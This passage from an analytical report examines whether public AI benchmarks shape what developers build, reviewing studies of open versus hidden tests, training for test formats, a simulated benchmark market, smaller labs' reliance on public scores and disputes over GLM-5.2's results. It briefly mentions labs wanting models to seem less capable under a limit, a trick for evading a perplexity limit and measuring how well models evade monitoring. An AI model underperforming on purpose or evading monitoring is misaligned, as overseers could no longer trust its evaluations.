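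This objection implies that a shared measure can steer developers. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, half working on pretraining and half on reinforcement learning. If a limit stops the lab from using further gains in pretraining, it has a good reason to move some pretraining researchers to reinforcement learning, even though it has learned nothing new about its models and its customers want the same things as before. The measure has changed which abilities the lab pursues and how. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the exchange, also describes Anthropic's concern that labs might use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

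The concession is narrow because an ordinary benchmark has no limit attached. A developer that ignores SWE-bench breaks no promise and loses only some attention, whereas one that crosses an agreed limit could be challenged by auditors, rivals and perhaps governments. Labs also want high scores on ordinary benchmarks and sometimes tune models to get them, but under a limit they would want their models to seem less capable than they are.

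*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of how a developer could evade a perplexity limit. The developer could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test passage. Since −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z would make the perplexity infinite, and the model would pass any limit despite its capabilities. Auditors would catch this trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones and think someone competent would have to inspect the training methods and data.

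Larsen and colleagues also describe a delayed effect that benchmarks don't have. A lab that isn't allowed to train a stronger model can still discover how to train one, so unused improvements accumulate. If the lab later breaks the limit, or the limit is loosened, the lab could catch up very quickly. They still favour the proposal because progress would be slower in the meantime, but they would prefer it to restrict research into better training methods too.

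People who accept the redundancy argument can answer that Kaplan made a prediction, and that his figures show labs moving towards reinforcement learning even without a limit on loss. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss because reinforcement learning worked. A limit might only add to a shift that was already happening for other reasons. Kaplan also works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, and a rule based on loss would affect some labs more than others.

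Still, neither side in the dispute argued that labs would behave the same regardless of the shared measure. Kaplan wants labs to track several things together, including a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For overall ability, he suggests a number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch calculates from benchmark scores. If labs agreed to a limit on that index, high scores on the public benchmarks they now try to win could force them to stop.

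## Evidence that compares open tests with hidden ones

To estimate a public benchmark's effect, researchers could write tests for many similar abilities, publish half of them at random, and tell nobody that the rest exist. A year later, they could check whether models had improved more at the abilities with published tests. This would approximate the ideal comparison, in which developers work on the same ability once with a public benchmark and once without.

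Most of the best available studies compare scores on open and hidden questions, using benchmarks that developers already knew about. This is easier than measuring how publishing a benchmark changes developers' plans, but it shows only how hiding the questions affects scores, because developers can still aim for a high score on questions they have never seen.

### Do benchmarks last longer when their questions are hidden?

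If developers mainly raise their scores by training on leaked questions, a benchmark with hidden questions should take longer to saturate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tested this on 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports on new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers. They kept text-only benchmarks that had appeared in at least five reports and had good enough data on scores, then added some others to fill gaps, such as benchmarks in languages other than English.

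Of the 60 benchmarks, 56 had open questions and four had hidden ones. Twenty-nine of the 60 were highly saturated. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in saturation between the two groups, though they had expected the open benchmarks to be more saturated.

Their measure of saturation depends on how far apart the top five models are, compared with the random error in their scores. If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, then:

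Effective size = √(number of questions)

Standard error of the gap = √(s₁(1 − s₁) / effective size + s₅(1 − s₅) / effective size)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth best scores 0.86 on a benchmark with 400 questions. The effective size is 20, which makes the standard error about 0.103. R is therefore 0.04 / 0.103, or about 0.39, and the index is about 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, so this benchmark would be highly saturated.

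The square root is meant to stop the size of a test from dominating the result, but a standard calculation would use all 400 questions. The standard error would then be about 0.023, R would be about 1.74, and the index would fall to 0.05, which is low. The figure of 29 saturated benchmarks is therefore quite sensitive to this choice. The comparison between open and hidden benchmarks is less sensitive, because the same formula applies to both.

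Akhtar and colleagues found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, and they recommend that benchmark makers write more questions. The formula also accounts for part of this result. If two models' scores stay the same but the number of questions rises from 400 to 10,000, the index drops from 0.86 to 0.47. The drop is reasonable because more questions help to separate models, but it isn't evidence of how developers behave.

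### Why four hidden benchmarks can't settle much

Even if none of the four hidden benchmarks had been highly saturated, a simple count would have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would have about a 6% chance of giving the same result. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which contain more information than a count, but four values can reveal only a very large difference. An earlier version of the paper classed eight benchmarks as private and also found no meaningful difference. The change from eight to four suggests that it is not always easy to classify a benchmark as open or hidden.

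Only the questions of the four hidden benchmarks were secret, so the benchmarks were still public targets for developers. The sample could not include benchmarks known only inside one company, because the researchers needed public scores to calculate the index.

Finally, the index measures crowding at the top at one moment, whereas the dispute is about how soon developers reach an ability. If five models all scored 30%, the index would be 1, its highest value, although none of them could do most of the tasks. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 although the top models scored only about 79%. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, 11.4 points separated the first model from the fifth, and the index was 0.22. The index would fall if one lab moved far ahead of the others, even if a public benchmark had prompted its progress. Crowding can also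 come from faulty tasks, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

Two of the study's other results are more relevant to the redundancy argument. Benchmarks that appeared in more developers' reports were no more saturated than the others (the correlation was 0.05, well within chance). If competition for public scores were making models more alike, one might expect the most widely reported benchmarks to be the most saturated. This result supports redundancy only slightly, because nearly every benchmark in the sample was popular. Comparing popular benchmarks with very popular ones can't show what would happen to an ability that had no benchmark.

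Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly tune their models to a fixed target until the scores converge, but acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. A supporter of the redundancy argument could explain the pattern equally well by pointing out that models have improved at almost everything, so a test from 2020 would be easy by now even if no developer had ever looked at it.

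The main result has the same problem, because critics and defenders of benchmarks can both explain why hiding the questions made no difference. Critics can say that developers were still pursuing the published subject, and defenders can say that developers were improving at it anyway.

### Training for a familiar kind of test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much of the apparent progress in language models came from training for a kind of test rather than memorising its questions.

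The study tested 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into chat assistants. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The main tests were MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

The researchers divided the models at November 2023 because developers began reporting relevant changes in pretraining around then. Alibaba added examples of instructions and answers to the pretraining data for its Qwen models. Stability AI rewrote some of its data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta took a less direct approach with Gemma and Llama 3, testing different data mixtures and using benchmark results to help choose among them.

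Newer models may also score better simply because their developers spent more on computing. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the equation:

Score = chance level + α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × N

Here N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The middle term lets scores rise with computing power once a model is large enough to do better than guessing. θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power.

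That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot, often from chance level to well above it, while newer ones improved much less. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

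To check this explanation, the researchers tried to recreate the newer models' lead by giving some of the extra training to copies of the larger older models. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had beaten the older ones. When the copies and the originals then received the full extra training, the advantage disappeared.

### Knowledge or exam technique?

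The newer models could also have led on MMLU because they had memorised questions. To test for this, the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense).

Testers usually score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag by calculating the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. They count the most probable answer as the model's choice, and the model never sees a list of options. MMLU prompts list four options, and the model picks one. The researchers rewrote ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in the MMLU format and also tested MMLU without the list.

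| Test and format | Newer models' lead | Lead after equal extra training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, options listed | about 7 points | about half a point, not significant |
| MMLU, no list | not significant | not tested |
| ARC Challenge, no list | not significant | not tested |
| ARC Challenge, options listed | 12.0 points | not significant |
| HellaSwag, no list | not significant | not tested |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 points | not significant |

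The newer models did better on the same questions only when the options were listed, which memorised answers can't easily explain. The models had become better at multiple-choice exams without knowing more about the subjects.

The redundancy argument does not easily explain the multiple-choice result. Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A, B, C and D, so usage and revenue would give developers little reason to train models for that format. But MMLU, one of the most influential benchmarks of the period, used it. The most likely explanation is that public tests influenced how developers trained their models, whether or not anyone intended it. A team that chooses its data mixture by comparing MMLU scores will favour data that teaches multiple choice.

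But this mostly supports the least worrying of the effects described earlier, in which scores rise without a gain in ability. The researchers compared the best models at each level of computing power and found that judging progress since November 2023 by raw MMLU scores would overestimate it about sixfold. Without MMLU, developers' models would have known just as much but been worse at answering multiple-choice questions.

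The mathematics result is harder to classify. Practising hundreds of thousands of word problems makes a model better at them, and pupils do ask for help with such problems. Before the extra training, the newer models solved more problems than the older ones, so anyone who used them without that training benefited. But the extra training took little compute compared with pretraining, so a developer that had not prepared its model early could have caught up quickly. The benchmark may have led developers to teach this skill earlier in training, but it is unlikely to have made the skill available much sooner.

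The study can't show that benchmarks caused the change in training. Developers were also building chat assistants, which gave them a separate reason to include questions and answers in their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out the assumptions needed for a causal reading, and a reader can reasonably doubt some of them. They also needed downloadable models with known amounts of training data, so their sample leaves out the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They got similar results from similar experiments on 36 instruction and chat models, so the pattern isn't confined to base models.

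### Old questions and fresh equivalents

Another way to detect preparation is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has both open and private questions. It estimates each model's ability from each set separately, using 47 combinations of models and settings.

The two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They were also close to equal, which matters because a correlation could miss inflation that raised every model's score by the same amount. For most models the difference was well within the random error, and no model did much better on the open questions. Leaked questions evidently weren't distorting the ranking at the time of these tests.

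This is reassuring about GIM's scores, but it is weak evidence about the effect of publishing GIM. The benchmark was new, so developers had probably had little time to train on its open questions. If a developer did try to improve at this kind of task, its model would get better at both sets of questions, and the two estimates would still agree. **Open and hidden scores should match closely if a benchmark had no influence, and also if it led developers to build the ability it measures.** Only training that helps with the open questions alone would produce a gap.

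*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) found large gaps between models' scores on established public benchmarks and their scores on freshly generated questions. By its measure, the public benchmarks overestimated Alibaba's Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi models the most, in some cases by more than 100%. Models did notably better in economics, finance, biology and physics than in other fields on the public benchmarks, but about equally well in every field on the fresh questions. This suggests that training had prepared them for the public tests in those four subjects.

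The more closely the two sets of questions match, the more convincing a gap like this is. If the fresh questions are harder, or of a different kind, even models that weren't trained on the open ones will do worse on them. Differences in difficulty can also produce the opposite gap. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 open questions than on the 112 hidden ones, and only seven did better on the open questions. The open questions were probably harder, and *AusClinBench* warns that its comparison is not a test of contamination.

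Developers can also create a gap by choosing which results to report. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V4 model competed with the best American ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, then evaluated V4 on a list of benchmarks it had fixed in advance. It found weaker results on some benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report, including PortBench, a hidden software engineering test. DeepSeek may have trained for the benchmarks it reported, or it may have run many more and published only the flattering results.

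### A simulated market for benchmarks

A simulation lets researchers change one thing about a benchmark while holding everything else fixed, which they can't do in reality. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated AI industry for this purpose in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. It contains six developers, an organisation that runs benchmarks, a regulator, four kinds of funder, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month.

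Each developer's model has some ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and work as an agent. Every benchmark gives these areas different weights, and a model's score is the weighted total plus some random error. Each month, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, then see their new scores. They start with a rough estimate of each benchmark's weights and improve it whenever a score surprises them. Customers and funders move towards developers with high scores, but customers' satisfaction depends on the models' true abilities.

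The simulation starts with four benchmarks, based on real ones such as MMLU, and adds nine more later. Dave and colleagues ran it with five mixes of open and hidden tests. In one mix, all 13 benchmarks were open. Another, meant to resemble 2024 and 2025, had eight open, three partly hidden and two fully hidden. The other three had mostly hidden benchmarks, only hidden benchmarks, and, as a control, hidden benchmarks that kept the same weights as the open ones.

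They ran each mix with language models making the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, and again with simple fixed rules instead. The main measure was the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it best matched. A large positive gap means customers are much less satisfied than the score suggests.

When all 13 benchmarks went from open to hidden in the runs with language models, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, it shrank on nine and widened on four. On the three named benchmarks, the gap widened in all ten runs with language models and in at least 96% of the 50 runs with fixed rules.

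Hiding a test can make its score a less accurate measure of a model's usefulness, as the simulation's clinical reasoning benchmark illustrates. This benchmark depends mostly on knowledge, which has a weight of 0.65. Suppose, using invented numbers for the rest, that reasoning has the other 0.35 and that a developer's model has a level of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning. Its score on the open version is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8, or 0.605. If the hidden version weights the two areas equally, the same model scores 0.65, which is 4.5 points higher, but it is no more useful to a doctor. Developers in the simulation were stronger in reasoning than in knowledge because the 13 benchmarks together gave reasoning more weight.

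This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Dave and colleagues give hidden questions somewhat different weights, reasoning that leaks, training for the test and deliberately difficult questions all make hidden tests behave differently from open ones. In the control, where hidden benchmarks kept the same weights, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. So secrecy matters in this simulation because the hidden tests measure something slightly different. The researchers did not check whether any real benchmark behaves like clinical reasoning.

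Dave and colleagues checked whether the developers built different abilities when the tests were hidden. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities differently, and on 11 of the 13 benchmarks there was no detectable effect on the abilities themselves. This gives only limited support to the redundancy argument, because the rule-following developers had no information about which benchmarks were hidden and could respond only to the scores they received. A real company would know which tests were hidden, and might decide that a hidden test was harder to exploit or more impressive to win. Dave and colleagues did not do the same calculation for the language models, which might have adjusted their plans more.

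A much bigger omission for this question is that the simulated developers have no private internal evaluations, as Dave and colleagues acknowledge. The developers get some information about customers' needs, but they depend on public scores to measure their own models. The redundancy argument is that real developers don't depend on public scores, so the simulation assumes what is in dispute.

In the simulation's runs with fixed rules, the gap for clinical and legal reasoning never widened when the opening benchmarks included a test of professional expertise. The first few benchmarks affected what developers went on to build, and so affected later scores on other tests. This follows from the simulation's rules, because developers invest where they think benchmarks and customers will reward them. Still, it suggests how a better version might work. That version could give developers private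 tests of varying quality, then remove one public benchmark at a time to find out how good the private tests must be before the public one stops mattering. The answer would still depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the simulation would then address this report's question.

### How to test the argument directly

Of these results, the multiple-choice experiments come closest to contradicting the redundancy argument, because developers' models improved at something that public tests rewarded and customers hardly wanted. The comparisons of open and hidden questions can't show whether that argument is right, though they would help to judge whether a score is trustworthy, which is mostly what their makers wanted to know.

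Publishing tests at random would be far more informative. Suppose researchers write tests for 20 pairs of similar abilities and toss a coin to decide which test in each pair to publish. After a year, new models have improved by an average of 25 points on the abilities with published tests and 20 points on the others, so publication seems to have added 5 points. That is about three months of progress at the 20 points a year seen without publication.

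The uncertainty would be large. If the difference had a standard deviation of 10 points across pairs, the standard error of its mean would be 10 / √20, or about 2.2 points. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.4 points, or from less than two weeks to more than five months. Halving that range would take 80 pairs, and good tests are expensive to write.

The researchers would also need a fresh set of hidden questions for every published ability, so that leaked answers didn't count as progress. They could keep the secret tests from developers by running them on downloaded models or on protected hardware like that used in Google DeepMind's pilot with outside evaluators. Training for a published ability might still improve the secret ability it is compared with, so the study would underestimate the effect. Most new benchmarks also attract little attention, so the average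 effect might be close to zero even if a few famous benchmarks had a large one.

A cheaper study would build on the multiple-choice experiments. Researchers could write questions on the same subject in several unfamiliar formats, publish a benchmark in only one of them, and later test new models in all of them. If new models improved only in the published format, developers would have learned to do well on the test. If the models improved equally in every format, and faster than in comparable subjects without a benchmark, the benchmark would probably have improved the models' ability in the subject.

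The leading labs could answer much of the question from their own records. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on 62 AI systems, acknowledges that developers' private evaluations and internal training records may be much denser than anything outsiders can see. The most useful disclosure would be a list of private tests with the date each came into use. If a lab had a good test of repairing whole software projects before SWE-bench came out in 2023, that would be strong evidence that the public benchmark was redundant in that case. If the lab's first such test appeared six months after SWE-bench and copied its format, the public benchmark probably helped.

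A lab could also re-examine its past choices between candidate models. Engineers keep the candidates' scores, so they could remove one public benchmark and count how often a different model would have won. If four out of 200 choices changed, the benchmark gave the lab very little guidance beyond its other tests, but 60 changes would mean the lab was relying on it. Repeating this without any public benchmarks would show how much the lab depends on them as a group.

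Outsiders can't tell from old scores whether a public ranking made a lab try harder. They would need to know how many engineers and how much computing power the lab assigned to improving an ability in the months before and after a rival took first place on a benchmark for it. Labs have good commercial reasons to keep these figures secret, but they could show them to an auditor who published only the size of the change. The auditor would also have to check what else happened in those months, because a rival that takes first place has usually just released a better product, and the lab may be responding to that instead.

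## Small labs, open-weight developers and academic groups

A leading lab might be able to show from its records that it had a good private test before the public one appeared, but many smaller developers would have no such test. The argument that public benchmarks are redundant relies on developers having private tests and demand signals. Obtaining these takes money and customers, and a developer short of both may have little except public benchmarks to guide it.

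### What smaller developers lack

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, releases its GLM models for anyone to download. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the company's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 160 times Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025. Anthropic's leaders discussed spending $1 billion or more on training environments in a year, and even $1 billion is nearly ten times Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

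A company of that size can pay experts to write private tests for some of the abilities it may want in a model, but not all of them. A public benchmark supplies the questions for free, and an outside body often pays to run them too. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on nine tests of ability and published the scores beside those of four rivals, so Z.ai could see where its model was weak without organising the tests itself.

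Open-weight developers also see little of how people use their models, because other people run them, much of the time through specialist hosting companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, about twice as many as OpenAI's interface for business customers handled at the end of March. A developer whose model runs on Fireworks may learn that the model is popular, but not which requests it handles badly.

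The loss is only partial, since Z.ai also runs GLM-5.2 for its own users. Many open-weight developers, including Alibaba, Meta and Google, are large companies with a great deal of usage data. The argument about missing guidance applies much less to them than to small open-weight developers.

Large labs also care about public rank, but a little-known company has more to gain from a score that outsiders recognise. An investor who has never used Z.ai's GLM models can look up their place on a leaderboard, but would learn very little from a score on Z.ai's private tests. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion and planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. CAISI doesn't attribute the rise in the share price to benchmarks, and rapidly growing revenue would also help to explain it.

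Followers can learn from the leaders' products, a guide the leaders themselves lack. Z.ai's engineers can give Claude and their own model, GLM, the same request and compare the answers. They can also read that Claude Code brings in billions of dollars and conclude that they should build a programming agent. A small developer would therefore know roughly what to work on even if nobody published benchmarks. But it would have more trouble measuring how far behind it was, or telling which of two versions of its own model was better.

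### How academic groups use shared tests

A university group has little use for a test that nobody else can run. Suppose a doctoral student invents a way to make small models better at repairing code. Reviewers will ask whether it beats existing methods. If ten earlier groups had each used their own test, the student would have to rebuild and rerun all ten methods, and readers would have to trust that the student had done so fairly. With a shared test, the student can run one new experiment and compare the result with ten published scores, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the experiment.

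This way of working is older than language models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces it to a few steps: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow any method on the first, rank the results on the second, and let people compete. Hardt argues that the field has advanced mainly through competition for leaderboard places. His department's page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* goes further and describes the benchmark as the only thing that moderates the scientific activity of researchers, who otherwise try whatever they like.

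Hardt's best example of a public test that takes little computing power is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers report results on it. Researchers tried out designs for image-recognition software on CIFAR-10, then trained the promising ones on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs. A public benchmark was their main guide for improving their designs step by step. They had no customers to consult, and a private set of pictures would not have made their results any easier to publish.

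Later checks suggest that researchers competing for a higher rank on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were usually making real improvements, not only getting better at one benchmark. Models that ranked higher on CIFAR-10 mostly ranked higher on ImageNet too, and the ImageNet ranking held on many other sets of pictures. Researchers also built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, trained the main designs of the period on it from scratch, and got the same order, although the percentages changed from one collection to the next.

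Hardt is less confident about language models, partly because some have trained on far more test-like material than others, so a worse model can rank higher. Many current rankings also combine dozens of tasks, and adding a few weak models to one can change the order at the top. An academic group that climbs a modern leaderboard therefore has less reason to assume its method is better.

Public results can also redirect a whole field. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), gives two examples. In 1987, a speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the best AI could not beat simpler statistical methods, which helped bring on a long period of low interest and scarce funding. In 2012, a neural network with eight layers easily beat other methods on ImageNet, and interest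 returned. A private test could hardly have had either effect, because funders would not have seen the result. But faster computers and larger datasets also made neural networks attractive around 2012, so ImageNet was only part of the reason interest returned.

Most benchmarks never acquire that kind of influence. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster, 2021) examined how machine-learning researchers used datasets from 2015 to 2020. It found that researchers working on a given kind of task were concentrating on fewer datasets, often borrowed from other kinds of task, and that a few elite institutions had created many of the most popular ones. Academics can therefore depend heavily on public benchmarks without depending much on any particular one. If CIFAR-10 had not existed, for example, researchers might have used another set of small images in the thousands of papers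 that relied on it.

### The benchmarks that developers announced in 2025

Model announcements might show whether smaller and open-weight developers rely on different tests from the leading labs. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231 in all. Seven of the developers were Western (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Thirty-five of the models were closed, 94 were open-weight and 10 were fully open-source.

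Most of these benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 of those appeared in a single release. The most common, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone cited ten that it had made.

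Most of these benchmarks had only one developer quoting them, which is evidence against the idea that every new benchmark makes developers compete. The few that many developers quote could still have a large influence. Someone publishing a new benchmark should probably expect it to end up like the 146, unless there is a particular reason to think the large developers will adopt it.

To rank the benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers that mentioned each one by the number of releases that did, and took the square root:

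Popularity = √(developers × releases)

A benchmark gets a score of 6 if one developer mentions it in 36 releases, or if six developers each mention it in one release. The formula stops a company that releases dozens of models from deciding the ranking alone. The table compares the resulting ranks for closed and open-weight models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank among closed models | Rank among open-weight models |
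|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning | 16 | 2 |
| MMLU | older multiple-choice knowledge test | 35 | 6 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | 1 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | 4 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 6 | 10 |

The first three rows fit the expectation that open-weight developers rely more on public benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and the two versions of MMLU are cheap to run and easy to grade, which suits a developer without much money. MMLU dates from 2020, so a new score can be compared with years of published results. MMLU ranked first among the fully open-source models, but ten releases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

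Two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, however, ranked higher among closed models than among open-weight ones. Developers of closed models evidently care about public benchmarks too, but not always the same ones. One likely reason is that companies quote the tests on which their models look good. SWE-bench Verified requires a model to work through a repair in many steps, and closed models were generally better at this in 2025.

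Nationality could also explain some of the difference. LiveCodeBench ranked first among Chinese developers and sixth among Western ones, and MMLU-Pro ranked second and seventh. Chinese companies released many of the open-weight models, so comparing open and closed models is partly comparing China and the West. The comparison also doesn't separate small developers from large ones, because the open-weight group includes models from Google and Meta.

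Naming a benchmark doesn't prove that a developer trained towards it, since the developer may have first run it after finishing the model. A developer may also work for months on a benchmark and then not report it because the score was disappointing. Outsiders can rarely check which benchmarks a developer trained towards, even when they can download the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

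Two details in the dataset suggest that many mentions were promotional. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of work as an agent, and xAI once used it to illustrate "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. In addition, more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after reviewers at FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in July 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. That report would give an engineer using the exam to choose between two versions of a model a practical reason to drop it, but a marketing department would have much less reason to do so.

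Academics make up a shrinking share of the people who write benchmarks. Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. University researchers who need a recognised test will increasingly work towards one that a company's staff helped to write. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt sympathises with the view that benchmarks serve industry's goals and give large companies a built-in advantage. If so, the labs influence academics at least as much as academics influence them.

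### The dispute over GLM-5.2's scores

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said its coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. BestHub's *How GLM-5.2 Surpassed Claude Fable 5 to Top Design Arena Rankings* reports that the model scored 34.3 on PostTrainBench, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and second only to Opus 4.8. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent up to ten hours to improve a language model by training it further, then tests the improved model on other benchmarks. The article also reports that GLM-5.2 was about 1% behind Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, but 13% behind on SWE-Marathon, another such test.

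In July, CAISI agreed that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at coding but disputed how it ranked against closed models. CAISI relied partly on PortBench, its own hidden test, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Opus 4.6, which was older than either of the models Z.ai had chosen for comparison. CAISI questioned whether the public coding tests measured what Z.ai said they did, but it did not dispute the company's scores. When it repeated two of Z.ai's reported tests, in science and mathematics, it got the same results.

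| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | public | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench | hidden | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and by 36 on the hidden one, PortBench, which might suggest that GLM-5.2 was prepared for the public test. Odds, the share of checks passed divided by the share failed, give a fairer comparison because a gap of 10 points means more near the top of a scale than in the middle. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times as high on PortBench. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests.

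GLM-5.2 does suspiciously well on the public test compared with GPT-5.5, but it shows no sign of special preparation compared with Opus 4.8, unless Anthropic prepared its model just as much. GPT-5.5 may simply be very good at translating programs between languages, since it beats Opus 4.8 on PortBench and loses to it on SWE-bench Verified. Each PortBench score is also uncertain by 3 to 5 points. The table is better evidence that two coding tests can measure different skills than that Z.ai trained for one of them.

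Closed labs also chase public scores, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found memorised fixes in their models too. A more plausible difference is that a leading lab can check a gain on a public benchmark against stricter private tests, and a smaller developer often can't. Suppose one version of a model gains 4 points on a public coding test and nothing on a private one, while another gains 2 points on both. A developer with only the public test will keep the first version and miss a real improvement. A developer with both tests will probably keep the second, even if both developers want a higher public score.

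If that is right, public benchmarks influence smaller developers more, but part of that influence raises scores without improving ability. Because small developers lack private tests, they depend on public benchmarks and are more easily misled by them.

### How far open-weight models lag

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for hacking, using an index from Epoch AI.

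Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, used METR's time-horizon data and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The best closed models' time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

| Estimate | Model or ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months |
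| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | average on its general index | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | nearly 6 months |

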